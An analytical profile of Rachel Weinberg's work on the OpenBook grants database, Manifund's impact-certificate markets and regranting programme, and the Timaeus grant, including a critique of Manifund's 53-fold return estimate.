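# Rachel Weinberg's work at Manifund, Manifest and The Curve

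## OpenBook and the move to Manifund, 2022 to early 2023

Rachel Weinberg is a software engineer and event organiser in the San Francisco Bay Area. She and Austin Chen founded Manifund, a nonprofit website where donors fund charitable projects, many of them in AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm. In 2024 she helped run Manifest, a yearly forecasting festival in Berkeley, and founded The Curve, an invitation-only conference on the future of AI. The first Curve drew 220 people, according to the Golden Gate Institute for AI's *The Curve 2025* (2025). The institute, a think tank, now runs the conference, and its *The Curve* page lists the founding team as Taren Stinebrickner-Kauffman, Steve Newman and Weinberg.

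Much of this work grew out of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good, and whose donors fund a large share of AI safety research. Weinberg's earliest publicly documented programming project in EA is OpenBook, a searchable database of EA grants that she launched in January 2023. Within weeks, Chen hired her to build the site that became Manifund.

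The two had met the previous August at Future Forum, a four-day conference in San Francisco. Weinberg was on the staff and Chen was a volunteer, according to Manifund (2023). *Announcing Future Forum* (isaakfreeman, Nikola and annachiu, 2022) projected about 250 attendees and gave the main aim as mixing effective altruists with people from Silicon Valley technology companies.

### Manifold and its charity arm

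Chen came to Future Forum as a co-founder of Manifold, a prediction market site he had started in December 2021 with James and Stephen Grugett. On a prediction market, people trade on whether an event will happen, so the price serves as a probability estimate. Manifold's users trade in play money called mana, and many asked why they should care about winning it. Switching to real money looked risky because the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives in the US, had shut down earlier real-money markets such as Intrade.

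Charity offered a way round this. *Manifold for Good*, a 2022 announcement by Manifold Markets, introduced a scheme that let users turn 100 units of play money into a one-dollar donation to any of about thirty charities, with Manifold covering the processing fees. Good forecasters won something of real value, the power to direct donations, without taking cash out. The company borrowed the idea from donor lotteries, in which people gamble with money they have already committed to charity.

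Manifold still needed a source of dollars, so in March 2022 it applied to the FTX Future Fund, the philanthropic arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. It proposed a bolder version, in which people would bet real money but have to donate all the proceeds, and asked the fund for a pool to match users' donations. The fund granted $500,000. Manifold was a for-profit company, so it set up a separate tax-exempt charity to receive the money. Manifund wrote in its review of 2023 that the grant was meant to put some real value behind mana and leave donation decisions to the site's best traders.

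FTX collapsed in November 2022, which ended the Future Fund. The charity survived, with its tax status, a board and a single programme to administer. Weinberg joined it a few months later. Its formal name is still Manifold for Charity, according to Manifund's website.

### OpenBook

In 2022, anyone who wanted to know where EA money went had to combine several sources. On the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, sawyer (2022), in *Is there an EA grants database?*, pointed out that the main funders published most of their grants but that the records were hard to search. These funders were Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), the Survival and Flourishing Fund and EA Funds. Two partial answers came within hours. Yonatan Cale made a spreadsheet that automatically pulled in grants from the first two funders, but could not easily add those from EA Funds. Misha Yagudin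 had commissioned a table of EA Funds' grants up to about the middle of 2021, and intended to keep it current but acknowledged that it might fall out of date. That October, as calebp (2022) explained in *EA Funds has a Public Grants Database*, EA Funds opened a database that covered only its own public grants and gave the fund, recipient, amount and a summary for each.

A far larger collection, the Donations List Website, already existed. Vipul Naik had been building it since January 2017, with contributions from Issa Rice. It tracks donations by individuals, private foundations and other bodies that the donors have made public or agreed to share. Its weakness was the interface. Half of Rice's introductory post, *Donations List Website*, is a tutorial that emphasizes features a casual visitor would miss. Weinberg admired the data but said she built another site because this one made it hard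 to find anything.

On 28 January 2023, Weinberg and Chen announced OpenBook, which collected about 4,000 grants in one place (Weinberg and Chen, 2023). Chen had supplied the idea, some of the code and many hours of debugging. Naik and Rice had made their data open source, so Weinberg wrote that she "mostly just had to build the UI" (user interface).

A visitor could search the grants by donor, recipient or cause area. Each organisation had a page listing every grant it had given or received, and sometimes its country or a review by the charity evaluator GiveWell. Each donation had a page with its intended use and any notes. The site also ranked the largest donors and recipients, and let visitors add a missing donation. Weinberg and Chen had in mind donors who wanted to check how much an organisation had already raised and where other donors they respected had given, and applicants who wanted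 to see what a funder had paid for before and who else funded similar work.

Weinberg explained in replies to readers how she and Chen put the data together. They took everything from the Donations List Website, then added the previous year's grants from EA Funds, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, because the site had fallen behind on those. They also removed some donations by Bill and Melinda Gates and by Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, because these donations "dominated the data but weren't very EA".

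Taking out the Gates money was reasonable, because visitors would have learned little about effective altruism from a ranking of the largest donors that included it. But the cut could make a charity that had received some of that money look poorer than it was, and OpenBook invited donors to use the site to check how well funded a charity was. The announcement did not mention the cut. Weinberg explained it a day later, when a reader asked where the data came from.

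Readers liked the site and quickly found faults in it. Zach Stein-Perlman reported that many of the cause labels were wrong. Weinberg had noticed this minutes after posting, traced it to a probable bug in how the site displayed labels after a search, and soon reported a fix. Other readers found the "Centre for Effective Altruism" and the "Center for Effective Altruism" listed as two organisations, and the Against Malaria Foundation listed twice, once with its initials. The site's main purpose was to add up each organisation's grants, and a duplicate listing split them into two totals that were both too low. Weinberg fixed the duplicates within days.

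Tyler Maule pointed out that every source named its cause areas differently and some left the field blank, so no display fix could make the categories comparable. Maule suggested keeping the funders' terms as labels and sorting all grants into a few broad categories that added up to 100%, and had already done much of that mapping. Vaidehi Agarwalla wanted to download search results and to combine search criteria, for example to find all of Open Philanthropy's biosecurity grants. Weinberg's list of planned features already included standard cause areas, along with user edits, bulk uploads and accounts that would let organisations and donors manage their own pages.

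### Upkeep, and the sites that came after

A week after the launch a reader, JaimeRV, asked who would keep the site up to date. Weinberg called this "the hard part". EA Funds and Open Philanthropy released their grants as spreadsheet files, and she had already written scripts to read them. Other sources needed manual work, such as the grants programme of Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten (ACX), which she expected to be "super annoying". She therefore meant to cover only the major funds and leave out the many small donations that Naik and Rice had gathered from blogs and elsewhere, though she might include data from Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income. She did not want to spend more than about three hours a month on updates.

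The estimate shows how much OpenBook had depended on Naik and Rice, who had spent years compiling the data. The site could take over their results all at once, but keeping pace with them would have taken the same work again.

The site then faded from view, though neither Weinberg nor Manifund seems to have announced that it was closing. At the end of 2023, Manifund still listed a merger with OpenBook among its ambitious ideas for 2024. The combined site would have let people record their own donations, look at other people's and discuss them. By 2026, other people were building replacements for OpenBook.

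*EA Grants Database* (Foerster, 2026) is the closest to the original idea. Brian Foerster launched the site in February to gather grants from the major EA funders, and designed it around the problem Weinberg had named. It uses only data that the funders are likely to keep publishing, and Foerster updates it with a script that runs in seconds. Foerster also rejected features that would be hard to maintain. Early users found faults much like OpenBook's. Coefficient Giving's grants appeared to stop in September, and the smallest entries looked like errors in reading the source files. Foerster fixed both within days. The design limits the site's coverage, since it leaves out donors who publish nothing in a usable form.

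Manifund made the opposite choice later in the year with Trace, which covers only AI safety but aims to be as complete as possible within it. At launch it covered $2.8 billion from more than 700 funders, in over 4,500 grants going back to 2003. *Announcing Trace* lists OpenBook among several earlier databases, none as comprehensive as Trace's makers wanted. Automated programs collect data from most of the sources, and where a funder reports no figures, Trace includes a rough estimate, labeled as such. The site's list of sources gives the date of the last update for 23 of them, all in the last week of August 2026. These include the ACX grants, which Weinberg had used as an example of tedious manual work.

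An AI system now assigns most of Trace's cause areas, and the site warns that these labels may be wrong. The site also credits Naik's website as a "spiritual predecessor" and notes, at Naik's request, that the data from there is preliminary and that nobody has fully checked it. OpenBook had taken most of its records from the same collection, but its announcement did not include such a warning.

Trace is Manifund's project, not Weinberg's, and by November 2026 Manifund no longer listed her on its team. In April, *We’re building grantmaking.ai* (Brooks, 2026) introduced a third new site, which emphasizes projects that still need money and includes information about whom to trust. Three groups took up the task in one year, which suggests that Weinberg and Chen were right about the need in 2023, and that a few hours a month were never going to be enough to meet it.

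### How Chen hired her

Readers were still asking about OpenBook's upkeep when Weinberg moved on to a different site. Alexander wanted to run a small round of ACX grants for forecasting projects using impact certificates, which are tradable shares in a charitable project that pay out if a funder later rewards its results. He had asked Manifold to build a marketplace for them. Manifold's staff were busy, so Chen, who had seen Weinberg's programming, including OpenBook, offered her a six-week consulting contract. They later renewed it, and by July 2023 it had led to a full-time job offer.

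Chen and Weinberg were already a couple. Their relationship was public by November 2022, when Alexander mentioned it in *Mantic Monday*, Astral Codex Ten's column on prediction markets. They married in June 2023. That July, an anonymous commenter on the EA Forum questioned Weinberg's role in handing out Manifund's grants, and Chen acknowledged the potential conflict of interest. Chen said the offer followed careful thought and conversations with Alexander and the charity's board of advisers.

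How reassuring this is depends on who was consulted. Alexander was the customer for the new site and had written about the relationship months earlier, so he already knew about it. The board's part is harder to judge. Manifund had a board of three at the end of 2023, including Chen, and if those were the advisers in question, only two board members besides Chen considered the decision. Chen mentioned no other candidates. However, the first commitment was for only six weeks. Chen also compared Weinberg's work to what one would expect of a new graduate at Google, and invited technically minded critics to read her code in Manifund's public repository.

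OpenBook was relevant evidence that Weinberg could do this job. Alexander needed a public website that showed projects, the people behind them and the money they received, and Weinberg had just built something similar for past grants. Chen had debugged OpenBook with her and knew her work first-hand, but was not an outside judge of it.

Manifund's accounts of the start differ slightly. Chen placed Alexander's request "around February", but Manifund's *OpenPhil Grant Application* dates the beginning of the project to January 2023. The 2023 review says Chen brought Weinberg on full-time from the outset and doesn't mention the trial contract. Chen's July 2023 explanation is more detailed and closer to the events, so it is the better guide. The founders agree that they built the first version together. The review says this took two weeks, and the application form Manifund filled in later that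 year dates the release to February.

Weinberg seems never to have worked on Manifold's market site. She traded there, as Alexander's column shows, but she joined through the charity. When Manifund applied to Open Philanthropy later in 2023, it had a team of two, and only Chen still split his time between Manifund and Manifold.

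## Building Manifund and its market in impact certificates, 2023 to 2024

Weinberg wrote most of Manifund's code after the first version, and in July 2023 she described herself as basically the only person adding to it. At the end of the year she worked there full-time and Chen about half-time. In its review of 2023, Manifund admitted that this was not much staff time for everything it wanted to do.

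She also built a dashboard that showed EA Funds applicants the status of their applications, using data from EA Funds' own system. Weinberg made the whole site in under two weeks. Manifund saw the job as a test of whether it could act as a software consultancy for other EA organisations, and rated it 7 out of 10.

Manifund sent $2.06 million to 88 projects in 2023. Impact certificates, which Alexander had asked for and the site was built around, funded 34 of those projects in their first year but made up only about $45,000 of the money, or about 2% of the total. Most of the rest went out through regranting, in which a donor gives chosen individuals budgets to make grants from. Technical AI safety received $1.57 million.

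### How a certificate works

To raise money through impact certificates, a founder posts a proposal and sets the minimum funding the project needs to go ahead. Investors then bid by naming an amount and a valuation, which is a price for the whole project. For example, an investor who offers $3,000 at a valuation of $6,000 is bidding for half of the project.

Manifund's *Impact certificates* explains the auction. The site accepts bids from the highest valuation downwards until all the shares are gone, and every winner pays the price set by the lowest successful bid. Suppose a project needs $5,000 and attracts four bids:

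- $1,000 at a valuation of $10,000
- $3,000 at $8,000
- $2,000 at $6,000
- $3,000 at $5,000

The top three bids total $6,000, which buys the whole project at a valuation of $6,000, and the lowest bidder gets nothing. If the only bids were $2,000 and $3,000, both at a valuation of $10,000, the project would go ahead with half its shares unsold, and those would go on the market at the same price. Two bids of $2,000 would fall short, and nobody would pay.

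Investors can trade their shares while the project runs. Afterwards a retroactive funder, a donor who pays for results already achieved, decides what the project was worth and offers to buy the shares. If that funder values the project at $18,000, an investor who paid $3,000 for half of it receives $9,000.

Chen and Weinberg (2023), in *Manifund x AI Worldviews*, gave an example from Open Philanthropy's essay contest on AI. Alice enters an essay and offers to sell 20% of her possible winnings at a valuation of $5,000. Bob buys the stake for $1,000. If Alice wins the $25,000 third prize, she pays Bob $5,000 of it.

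| Outcome | Alice without the sale | Alice with the sale | Bob's profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essay wins $25,000 | $25,000 | $21,000 | +$4,000 |
| Essay wins nothing | $0 | $1,000 | −$1,000 |

Alice gives up $4,000 if she wins in return for $1,000 if she doesn't. Chen and Weinberg presented this mainly as hedging, because contests often pay a few winners well and everyone else nothing.

They advised authors to ask for their expected winnings or slightly less. An author with a 5% chance at each of the three prize levels should start at around $5,000 and go no higher than $5,625, which is 5% of the three prizes' $112,500 total. At $5,000, Bob would pay $1,000 for his fifth, which would be worth $1,125 on average. His expected return would be 12.5%, but he would lose his money 85% of the time.

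### The forecasting mini-grants

The first market, for forecasting projects, opened in March 2023. Sources give its prize pool as $20,000 to $40,000 because the pool changed. Alexander promised in Astral Codex Ten's *Announcing Forecasting Impact Mini-Grants* to spend three times whatever investors put in, up to $20,000. An anonymous donor then offered another $20,000. Alexander said in Astral Codex Ten's *Impact Market Mini Grants Update* that he would take it only if there were enough good projects to spend it on. Manifund used the $40,000 figure when it applied to Open Philanthropy. Alexander eventually spent about $31,000.

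He reported the outcome in Astral Codex Ten's *Impact Market Mini Grants Results*, which lists 18 funded projects, while Manifund lists 20. Five judges valued each project, and Alexander offered the median. Investors had put in $33,220, but the medians added up to $21,125, and just one project earned its investor a profit. Alexander and Chen then raised their offers for two others they especially liked, which brought the total to $31,125 and the number of profitable projects to three. Investors as a group did worse than those totals suggest, because some founders had kept shares and received part of the payout.

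The one clear winner was a course on rationality and effective altruism at the University of Maryland. Its founder, Max Morawski, expected about ten students and got 60. An investor had bought the whole project for $300, and the judges valued it at $7,500, a 25-fold return. Morawski had kept no shares, so he received none of that, though Alexander invited him to ask for some of his expenses.

Other results were more awkward. Investors gave the most money, $8,000, to a plan to subsidise real-money prediction markets, which the judges didn't particularly want. Nobody backed the Base Rate Times, a news site built on forecasts, because its founder valued it at $20,000. He made it anyway, and the judges would have paid $6,000 for it. The judges also had to value an unfinished scheme for funding journalism in India. One suggested $50,000, but the median valuation was $1,000. Alexander regretted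 this case in particular, since certificates were supposed to spare funders from guessing how a project would turn out.

Manifund gave the round 7 out of 10 and Alexander gave it 4. They agreed that the technology had worked, and Alexander thanked Chen and Weinberg for it. He scored the round low because of the investors' choices. Investors in such a market are meant to pick projects that the final buyers will value, but he and Chen disagreed with many of their picks.

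### The essay contest, and letting everyone invest

The Open Philanthropy contest went worse. It offered $225,000 in prizes, and Manifund hoped authors would want to sell some of their risk. Open Philanthropy allowed this but was not a formal partner. Manifund copied promising entries onto its site, approached their authors, and offered to buy 5% of any good-faith entry for $50. Only five essays became certificates, and none of the eventual winners took part. Manifund rated the experiment 2 out of 10. It also doubted that impact certificates suited essays, because the investment arrives after the author has done the work and so can't help fund it.

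The announcement prompted a lasting change in who could invest. It invited only accredited investors, who under US rules must have a net worth over $1 million or an income above $200,000 a year. A reader named Jason pointed out that this excluded most people, and suggested that others might buy shares if their part of any winnings went to charity. Weinberg first told him to stay tuned, then reported that "we've implemented something to allow everyone to participate now". Anyone could put money into a Manifund account, invest it and give the proceeds to charity, but unaccredited investors couldn't withdraw it. The deposit counted as a tax-deductible donation. She compared the system to mana, Manifold's play money.

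This opened the market to many more people, but it weakened one argument for certificates. In its explanation, Manifund quotes Alexander's point that private investors risk "their own money, not charitable dollars". Under the new system, the money is already a donation when someone invests it. If a project fails, charity bears the loss, unless the investor would otherwise have kept the money.

### ACX Grants 2024

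The largest test came with Alexander's next full grants round. He funded 34 of the 351 proposals he received and offered the others a place on the market. He wrote on Astral Codex Ten that about 140 applicants were interested and eligible, but only 44 had completed the paperwork when the market opened in March 2024. He told applicants missing from the site to email Weinberg. Anyone could invest, and all profits had to go to charity.

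Five retroactive funders agreed to consider buying the results: the next round of ACX Grants, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and three parts of EA Funds (the Long-Term Future Fund, the Animal Welfare Fund and the EA Infrastructure Fund). Manifold Markets' *ACX Grants 2 Pitch to Retro Funders* had particularly sought donors outside traditional EA areas, in fields such as biology and social science. Manifund described all the funders that signed up, apart from Alexander's ACX Grants, as EA funders.

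Investors put in about $50,000, which brought 12 projects up to their minimum funding at a combined valuation of around $200,000. Halfway through, Manifund saw little interest from investors, so it gave 24 volunteers $500 each to invest. The money came from the donor Anton Makiievskyi, who later added $5,000 to one volunteer's budget. These budgets came to about $17,000, so up to a third of the market's money may have come from him. Alexander's direct grants in the same round came to $1.35 million.

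Part of the trouble was that Alexander had already funded the proposals he thought obviously good, which left investors with the ones he had doubts about. The projects also covered so many fields that they were hard to compare.

### Does a retroactive funder pay more?

Weinberg defended the market's economics in an EA Forum thread that followed a post by Saul Munn, whom Manifund had just hired to run strategy and operations. In the post, *Retro funder profile & Manifund team recs*, Munn (2024) described the five funders and invited people to invest.

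A commenter called Zach objected with a simple example. A project costs $1 and will predictably produce results worth $10 to a funder. With an ordinary grant, the funder pays $1 and gains $9. In the market, an investor pays the $1 and the funder later pays the investor $10, so the funder gains nothing. If the founder keeps the shares, the $9 goes to the founder instead.

Weinberg answered that the funders had not agreed to pay the full value. Alexander had asked them to start from what they would have granted in advance and adjust it for the chance of success. Under his rule, a conference that merited a $20,000 grant when it had a 50% chance of success would earn $40,000 if it succeeded. She concluded that funders "get the same surplus as usual, just with more complete information".

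For example, 100 projects might each cost $1,000 and have a 1% chance of success. Grants to all of them would cost $100,000. A retroactive funder would pay nothing for failures and $1,000 ÷ 0.01 = $100,000 for each success. It should expect one success, so its expected bill is also $100,000, but the actual bill can vary a lot. If the projects are independent, there is a 37% chance that none succeeds and the funder owes nothing, and a 26% chance that at least two succeed and it owes at least $200,000.

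Zach then asked what the funder should pay in a harder case. A project costs $10, and the funder refuses a grant because it thinks the project has only a 1% chance of producing $100 of value. An investor with a higher opinion of the project pays for it, and it succeeds. Weinberg said the funder should pay $100, though she noted that the decision was up to each funder. She argued that a well-calibrated funder would still pay no more on average than it does with grants, because 99% of such projects would fail and cost it nothing.

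This answer used a different rule, since $100 is the full value of the result. The two rules give the same price only when a project is barely worth funding. Suppose success in the 100-project example is worth $500,000 to the funder. The funder would spend an expected $100,000 on it through grants, and the same under Alexander's rule. If the funder pays full value, it spends $500,000 and Zach's objection stands. Zach also noticed that Manifund's explanations were inconsistent, since the funder pays full value in the example with the $18,000 project.

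In Weinberg's defence, Zach had defined value as the most a funder would pay given its other options. A funder that pays this much does as well as it would with its next-best grant. But another commenter pointed out that most of a funder's grants are better than its next-best one, and that it loses those bargains if it always pays the maximum. He suggested basing the price on the funder's average grant instead.

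Weinberg's condition that the funder be well calibrated is important. If the funder puts the odds of success at 1% when they are really 2%, it will pay an expected $200,000 for projects that cost $100,000. Being right on average isn't quite enough either. Suppose half of the 100 projects have a 1.8% chance and the other half 0.2%, and the funder gives them all 1%. Investors who can tell the difference will back only the better half, spending $50,000 for an expected $90,000 in rewards. The funder still pays $100,000 per success, as it would have with grants, so Weinberg's claim holds, but the investors keep the whole gain from choosing well. That seems fair if the funder could not have found the better half itself, and wasteful if it could. In 2024 Alexander had at least looked at the proposals first.

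Her calculation also doesn't compensate investors for their risk. A 1% chance of $100,000 is worth the $1,000 it costs, so investors break even on average, and anyone who backs a single project will almost certainly lose everything. If they wanted an average return of 20% for the risk and the wait, the reward would have to be $120,000, and the funder would pay a fifth more than it does with grants. A commenter who had discussed the design with Alexander, Chen and Weinberg had the same worry on the investors' behalf.

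So the claim holds if investors are willing to act partly as donors. Manifund's users may well have been, since their profits could only go to charity. In the forecasting round, investors subsidised the funders by paying more for the projects than they got back. This kept the price down for the funders but gave investors little reason to invest again.

### The missing payout and the search for demand

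Munn had told investors to expect prizes in about a year. In October 2025 Alexander announced his next 42 grants in Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025*, and added that he hadn't got to the impact certificates yet. Neither he nor Manifund seems to have announced a payout since. Without a public result for Manifund's biggest market, readers can't judge its investors' choices or tell which pricing rule the funders would have used.

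Manifund had begun to lose confidence well before then. At the end of 2023 it still called certificates its most exciting project, but said the certificates had not found a market. They need founders, investors and retroactive funders all at once, and Manifund thought the funders were the hardest to find, because most donors are used to paying for plans rather than results. Good investors were scarce too, since they have to do the work of a grant evaluator. The system took a lot of explaining, and everyone had to wait months to learn whether a bet had paid off. Manifund had also hoped that investors would help the projects they backed, but saw little sign that they did.

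Two smaller rounds had similar results. The Manifold Community Fund paid $16,000 to 12 projects that served Manifold's users. Manifund dropped the auction for this round and added an automated trader that was always ready to buy or sell shares. Dropping the auction confused people more, and the automated trader's prices were too high. The best projects had received no investment, so Manifund concluded that a simple prize would have worked as well. An essay contest with the newsletter ChinaTalk attracted no investors. By spring 2024, Manifund had still not found a case in which certificates led to better funding decisions.

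Manifund no longer seems to run these markets with real money. Its website lists seven past rounds, including the contest and ACX Grants 2024, but puts ACX Grants 2025 under its ordinary causes. Chen (2026) wrote in *What happened to impact markets* that the plan to prove the idea through small tests "didn't pan out", because at that scale the mechanism wasn't worth the complication. When he proposed a conference session on the future of impact markets, nobody signed up.

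Chen still thinks impact certificates are the best way known to coordinate philanthropy at scale. He suggests that founders could get many of the same benefits by setting up ordinary companies, in which donors can already buy shares. For charities, Manifund plans to run demonstrations with fake dollars to show donors that it can judge impact well. Only then would it ask anyone to pay for impact.

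## Her $50,000 grant budget and what came of it, 2023 to 2026

Manifund launched its regranting programme in July 2023 with about $2 million, while the first impact certificates were still under way. The programme came to handle most of Manifund's money. It gives budgets to people called regrantors, who each decide on grants alone. The FTX Future Fund had pioneered the model and gave away about $100 million in six months.

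The donor paid into Manifund's charity and divided the money among regrantors. A regrantor who found a promising project wrote a public explanation of the grant. Manifund checked that the grant was legal, legitimate and within its charitable mission, then credited the money to the recipient's account on the site. Manifund expected most grants to take less than two weeks. Applicants could also post a proposal, which a regrantor or an ordinary donor could choose to fund.

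The case for regranting is that it is fast and draws on what individuals privately know. A regrantor may have worked with a researcher whom a large foundation has never heard of. But each grant depends on one person's judgement and acquaintances, so the choice of regrantors matters a good deal.

### Who got the money

The programme began with an anonymous donor, "D", whom Manifund met in May 2023. D had liked the Future Fund's system and wanted to put about $1.5 million into a similar one. D nominated five regrantors, who got budgets of up to about $400,000 each. Manifund thought five were too few for a lively discussion or a wide range of grants, so it added eleven more with about $50,000 each. It funded their budgets mostly from a general support grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

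Manifund chose the eleven itself, and deliberately included people with little or no record as grantmakers. It called this "hits-based delegating", comparing it to making many risky grants in the hope that a few do very well. Chen and Weinberg each received one of the budgets.

### The dispute

The anonymous commenter who questioned Weinberg's role that July objected that the co-founder's partner had received $50,000 to give away, with no history of successful grantmaking that they could find. They asked whether Manifund was simply choosing people it knew and liked.

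Chen answered with the account of Weinberg's hiring described earlier, and said the two budgets were mainly meant to let him and Weinberg use their own product. He also wrote that the programme was meant to let newcomers build a record with small stakes, and invited readers to judge the two grants Weinberg had recommended so far.

Weinberg conceded more than Chen did. She had been uncomfortable with the idea and at first told him she didn't want to do it. She agreed that it looked bad, and that she was unqualified in the sense that "I would not be hired as one in another context". But she thought it had been a good decision, because making grants had shown her what was wrong with the site. In a few weeks she had changed the questions that prompt a regrantor's write-up, the display of projects that needed more money, and the way applicants set funding targets, and had fixed many smaller things.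 According to Manifund's newsletter from the following week, she also added votes on individual grants and a new summary card that emphasised how much money each project still needed.

This is a good argument for letting her make some grants, but it is little help in deciding how many. A commenter with grantmaking experience agreed that nobody learns to make consequential decisions with $50, but thought the same argument might support a budget of $5,000 or $10,000. Chen disagreed, saying that $10,000 paid for one or two months of someone's salary, or roughly a single grant.

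Manifund's later figures support him on the size of a grant. The small regrantors had a pool of $400,000, started 11 grants and supported 41. Even if they spent the whole pool, their average contribution was below $10,000, whether or not the 41 include the 11. But those figures don't address another commenter's reply, that Weinberg could have given each project a fifth as much and learned just as much about the software. The same commenter asked what it meant for Manifold, a site built on play money, if only real money produced realistic behaviour. The experienced grantmaker answered that applicants take a funder with real money more seriously, and that a mock grantmaker is asking them for a favour. That is true, but it applies to a budget of $10,000 as well as to one of $50,000.

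Weinberg's other defence was that the money would otherwise have been "sitting in a bank account". This is weaker than it looks, because her budget could have gone to a new regrantor. A week after the launch, Manifund had 15 applications from would-be regrantors and was trying to raise money for the ones it liked. But its existing regrantors were slow to spend, with about $70,000 committed across six large grants by then, so a new one might have left the money idle too.

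One critic said only the anonymous donor, D, had standing to object to Weinberg's budget, and Weinberg replied that she and Chen had told their primary donor in advance. But D's money was for the five large budgets. Weinberg's came mostly from Manifund's own funds, so the charity's board and the donors who had given it general support were best placed to object. Chen said he had consulted the board about hiring her, but did not say whether it had also approved her budget.

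He pointed out that staff make the grants at every other EA grantmaking organisation. The comparison is partly fair, but those organisations hire people to judge grants, and Weinberg wrote in the same thread that she saw herself as someone who builds infrastructure.

### Her first two grants

One of the two grants Chen mentioned went to Rachel Freedman, an AI safety researcher and PhD student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, to help with medical expenses. Manifund's page *Rachel Freedman* shows that the project received $13,043 and later another $10,000. It is unclear how much of this came from Weinberg's budget.

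The grant came up as an example in a separate argument about privacy. Manifund published every grant, naming both parties and giving the reasons. A commenter who otherwise admired the site suggested that only donors should see details such as medical costs. Chen replied that in an ideal world almost nothing would be private, though he put the chance of changing course within a year at about 30%. Another reader noted that the policy was harder on people with rare names, since a search reveals much more about them than about a John Smith.

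Weinberg's second grant shows that she shared Chen's taste for openness. She gave $2,500 to Vipul Naik for the Donations List Website, from which she had taken most of OpenBook's data. The payment was retroactive, and she described it as just a reward, with no particular purpose. In effect, she was acting as the kind of funder that Manifund needed for its certificate markets and had trouble finding.

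She gave her reasons in Manifund's *Donations List Website (retroactive)*. Funders such as Open Philanthropy had worked hard to be transparent, but she thought the public benefited fully only when the data was easy to access and covered many funders at once. Most of her other reasons were ones she and Chen had given for OpenBook. Among possible harms, she considered that openness might damage EA's reputation, and wrote that "in that case the reputation kind of ought to be damaged".

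It's a sensible grant, and she knew the value of the work better than almost anyone because she had built a site on top of it. She had also used the recipient's data for free. A reader could distrust her judgement for that reason, or see the grant as the kind of reward retroactive funding is meant to provide.

### Timaeus

The grant that Manifund now talks about most came later that summer. Jesse Hoogland and three colleagues asked for money to spend six months testing developmental interpretability, a new approach that studies how structure forms in a neural network during training. Most interpretability research studies finished networks. Hoogland's team suspected that much of the structure appears in phase transitions, which are fairly sudden changes in how the network works. They planned to look for these transitions in small models whose internal structure researchers already partly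 understood, then check whether the changes they detected matched the structure found after training.

In the proposal on Manifund's site, the team claimed only that six months could produce papers and a clear idea of whether the approach was worth pursuing. They acknowledged that the research could inadvertently speed up AI capabilities, and included a confidential assessment of that risk. They had no other funding yet, but had sent similar funding requests to the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightspeed.

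Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher at Anthropic and one of the large regrantors, gave $100,000. He had mentored Hoogland in MATS, a programme that trains new AI safety researchers. Weinberg, Ryan Kidd and Marcus Abramovitch added money after Hubinger's contribution and recommendation. *What makes a good "regrant"?* (Richardson, 2025) puts the total at $143,200, which means the other three gave $43,200 between them. An equal split would make Weinberg's share $14,400, or about 10% of the total. Her actual share may have differed, but it was less than about 30%.

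In October 2023 the team announced a new organisation, Timaeus, and named Weinberg as one of the four main backers of its grant. It said it could use another $500,000, so her contribution was not more than the project needed. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $455,000 later that autumn. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gave grants of $2 million and $1.5 million in 2025. In June 2026 Timaeus announced that it was merging into Resolution, an AI safety organisation that received $160 million from Coefficient Giving, the foundation's largest AI safety grant.

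### Was it a 53-fold return?

Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) estimates what the early donors would have earned if Timaeus had been a startup. About half of Resolution's founding team came from Timaeus and half from the UK's AI Security Institute. Manifund cautiously credited Timaeus with $32 million, 20% of the new grant. That is 53 times the $599,700 Timaeus had raised in 2023. At that rate, the regrantors' $143,000 would have become $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million Manifund had budgeted for regranting in its entire history.

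Manifund calculated a return on investment from the money Timaeus raised by treating each year's donations as one funding round and assuming that Timaeus sold the same fraction of itself every year. If a company sells a tenth of its shares for $600,000 in one year and a tenth for $32 million in another, its value has risen 53-fold.

But a startup usually raises money by creating new shares, so an early investor's stake shrinks with each round. If Timaeus had sold 20% of itself through new shares in each of the three years after 2023, the early donors would have kept 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, of their original stake. Their $143,200 would be worth $3.9 million, a 27-fold return. Selling more than about 12% a year would bring the value below $5.2 million. Manifund's number is right only if the founders sell shares they already hold, as they do with impact certificates.

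The result is just as sensitive to how much of Resolution's grant belongs to Timaeus:

| Assumption | Return | Value of the $143,200 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% credit, no dilution (Manifund's estimate) | 53-fold | $7.6 million |
| 10% credit, no dilution | 27-fold | $3.8 million |
| 50% credit, no dilution | 133-fold | $19.1 million |
| 20% credit, 20% dilution a year | 27-fold | $3.9 million |

So the early donors did very well on any of these assumptions, if later funding measures success. Whether it does is the bigger problem. A startup's investors expect its profits to justify the price they paid eventually, but the $160 million is a budget for work that Resolution has yet to do, and it mostly reflects one foundation's opinion of the team. An experienced funder's opinion is some evidence of success, especially when the funder has watched the research for three years. But the figure also rises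 when funders have more to spend, and Manifund (2026) describes AI safety funding as "growing massively".

The estimate also doesn't show what would have happened without the regrants. Richardson, who works for Manifund, thought it "probable" that Timaeus would have received its later funding anyway. Hoogland was "pretty sure" the early support had played a significant role in winning the later grants, because other funders could see who was backing the team and why. He also said the money let the team start months earlier. This head start is the best-supported benefit, though it is very different from a quarter share of everything Timaeus later raised. Manifund argues that a few months can matter a lot when AI is moving this fast.

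The research record is a better guide to impact, though much harder to value in dollars. By 2025 Timaeus and its collaborators had published numerous papers, and Richardson judged, with low confidence, that they had answered the original question by showing that the approach was worth pursuing. A later Manifund grant to the group had more mixed results. According to Manifund's *Final update and close-out (August 2026)* (2026), the team didn't build the backdoor detector it had planned, although someone else completed a similar project. It also dropped a planned study of many-shot jailbreaking and worked on related questions instead. Another strand led to a position paper and to work published at ICML, a leading machine learning conference. The group seems productive, and it is normal for research plans to change, but nobody could infer a 53-fold return from this record.

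Manifund also chose the example after seeing how it turned out. It asked an AI system to rank its past regrants and drew its list of top hits from that ranking. This hardly affects the claim that one grant paid for the whole programme, because if the $7.6 million were real, the programme would have come out ahead even if every other grant had failed. It matters much more for anyone deciding whom to trust with the next budget, since among dozens of early grants a few will do well by luck.

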